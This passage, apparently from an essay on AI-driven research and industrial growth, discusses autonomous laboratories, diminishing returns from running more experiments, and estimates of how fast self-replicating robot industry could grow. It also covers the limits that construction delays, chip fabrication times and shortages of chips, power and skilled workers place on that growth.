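Later systems have run many more experiments, often with a more modest aim that is easier to check.

| System | Experiments | Main result |
|---|---|---|
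| A-Lab, 2023 | 355 recipes in 17 days | 41 claimed compounds, disputed |
| CRESt at MIT, 2025 | 3,500 tests in three months | One fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power per dollar of pure palladium |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026 | Over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds | A 40% lower cost of making one test protein |

The MIT researchers tried their catalyst in a working fuel cell, which is stronger evidence than an X-ray pattern alone. They describe the system as an assistant to human scientists. In the third project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. People still prepared and loaded supplies. The reported saving comes from a company's own measurement of one process, and it may be smaller for other proteins.

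Thousands of experiments led to one main result in each of these two projects. The failures were useful too, since they help a model choose what to try next, but additional experiments bring diminishing returns. If the quality of randomly chosen materials follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 and the best of 10,000 will be 3.9. Running a laboratory 4.2 times as long, and so testing 420 materials instead of 100, would raise the average best only from 2.5 to about 3.0. Choosing better candidates can therefore improve results more than running the laboratory through the night.

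Engineers can also get more data from each hour. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) made tiny semiconductor crystals in liquid flowing through thin tubes. Laboratories like theirs usually wait for a reaction to settle before measuring it. They instead kept changing the conditions and measured the liquid as often as every half second, which produced at least ten times as much data. The method suits liquids that an instrument can examine as they flow past, but it would not help with a powder that has to spend hours in a furnace.

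### Robots that build robots

Running an ordinary factory for longer hours gives a one-time increase in output, but if machines build more machines, longer hours raise the growth rate. Suppose a robot needs 4,000 working hours to build a copy of itself. The number of robots doubles every 100 weeks if they work 40 hours a week, and about every 24 weeks if they work all 168. The faster growth continues for as long as the robots keep copying themselves.

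In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an industrial explosion, in which AI systems and robots can replace nearly all skilled workers and so make everything they need to multiply, including mines, power plants and chip factories. They illustrate the incentive to build such robots with a $100,000 robot in a job that pays $50,000 a year. They assume the robot works about five times as many hours as an employee, because it takes no holidays, and so earns $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it pays for itself in less than six months. If it worked only an employee's hours with the same running costs, that would take four years.

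The calculation assumes that the price of robot work stays the same as robots multiply. Competition would push that price down, so the first robots would be far more profitable than later ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that outside investors would also pay for robots, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than the robots' own earnings allow.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has. He adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output in the best mix of industries. He measures physical output because prices would change too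 much for GDP to be useful.

| Assumptions | Time for output or factories to double |
|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: factories can copy themselves in two years and use 75% of capacity to do so | 2.5 years |
| Binder: nearly everything goes into growth, with 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| Binder: the same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Binder: half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
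| Binder: no fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Robots and chips make up a small part of output, so a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change Binder's result. His calculation, like Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about cheap artificial workers, needs no new inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that production methods will improve, so they expect growth to accelerate until natural resources run short. They note that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week but do not claim that industry will match this. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an interview with Tom Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling. It describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally factories build products atom by atom.

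Binder's strongest point is that machines already produce their own value in new goods quite quickly. People consume about four fifths of output today, partly because there would be no workers for extra factories. He starts from his weakest assumption, AI that can do every remote job and therefore control any robot. CRP's prototype is a long way from that. He also expects that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is true only if workers from the other nineteen tasks can learn the remaining one.

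FANUC already uses robots to help build robots, and its output grew by roughly 8% a year, from 350 robots a month in 1981 to about 8,000 four decades later. The company made its 500,000th robot by December 2017, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (2017), and its millionth by October 2023, according to *FANUC completes production of 1 millionth robot* (2023).

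Demand seems to have limited FANUC more than its production methods did, because customers did not need more robots of the kind it could make. In 2017 it announced a factory that would open 16 months later and raise its capacity from 6,000 robots a month to 11,000. Yet when it made its 750,000th robot, it was producing only 8,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics. FANUC's history shows that automating part of a robot factory is not enough to cause explosive growth in output. Robots that could do almost any job would have a far larger market, so this history is a poor guide to how fast their numbers could grow.

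### Processes that already work at night

Many production steps consist of waiting. Builders usually specify concrete by the strength it reaches 28 days after pouring. Factories can heat precast concrete so that it hardens overnight, but the foundations of a new plant often have to harden on site.

Running a factory at night doesn't make living cells grow faster, because they already grow around the clock. Suppose a company starts with 10 million animal cells that divide once a day and wants to fill a 12,000-litre tank with 10 billion cells per litre. This takes about 23.5 doublings, or more than three weeks, no matter how many robots the company owns.

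Chips take longer still. Plants make them on silicon discs called wafers, and in 2021 the American Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced designs. Packaging and testing can add about six weeks. Wafers spend much of the processing time waiting for machines, so a plant can rush an urgent batch, but this delays other batches.

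This kind of wait limits how often engineers can learn from a finished chip. If one round of production takes 18 weeks, they get fewer than three rounds a year, even if AI designs the next version in a minute. The wait doesn't limit how many chips a plant can make, because new wafers can enter every day.

Delays also slow self-expanding industry. Suppose that machines produce new machines at a yearly rate a, relative to the existing stock, and that each one starts work L years after its production. The growth rate g then satisfies

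g = a · e^(−gL)

because the machines that start work today come from the smaller stock of L years ago. A value of a = 0.7 gives Binder's doubling time of one year when there is no delay.

| Delay before new machines start work | Doubling time at a = 0.7 | Machines twice as productive | Ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 12 months | 5.5 months |
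| 3 years | 29 months | 20 months | 11 months |

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If machines become ten times as productive, a three-year construction delay means that doubling is only 2.6 times as fast. Robots that worked through the night could shorten construction, though not steps such as the hardening of concrete.

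Making a chip takes 12 weeks, which is no great obstacle to doubling output every year. A chip plant would have to start about 17% more wafers than it finished, to allow for growth during those 12 weeks. To double output every week, it would have to start 4,096 times as many as it finished. Weekly doubling is therefore implausible with anything like present chip plants, and depends on a much faster way of making computers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

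### Shortages of chips, power and builders

A robot boom would have to start with the factories and supplies already in place, and several of these have been scarce. In December 2025 the memory-chip maker Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from several key customers, and expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. AI chips use a special stacked memory that Micron says takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Micron's plants already ran day and night, so it could not fill the gap by adding a shift. Its next American plant, in Idaho, was due to produce its first wafers in mid-2027.

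Electrical equipment has been slow to arrive as well. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer. By the end of that year GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, had orders and reservations stretching into 2029. These waits come on top of the time that grid operators need to approve a connection.

Building a factory also takes experienced workers. In July 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help, and the plant began production in late 2024, more than three years after construction started.

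Robots with human skills could eventually relieve all three shortages, since they could install equipment and build transformers. High prices also encourage companies to expand, so a shortage in 2026 is poor evidence of a permanent limit, though it does affect how soon rapid growth could begin. Binder himself expects robot builders to compete for machine tools and construction workers at first, so prices of physical goods would rise before they fell.

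In his simulation of the first years after AI can do all human work, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling requires growth of 19% a year. China's electricity generation grew about 12% a year between 2000 and 2010, roughly tripling in one of the fastest large expansions on record.
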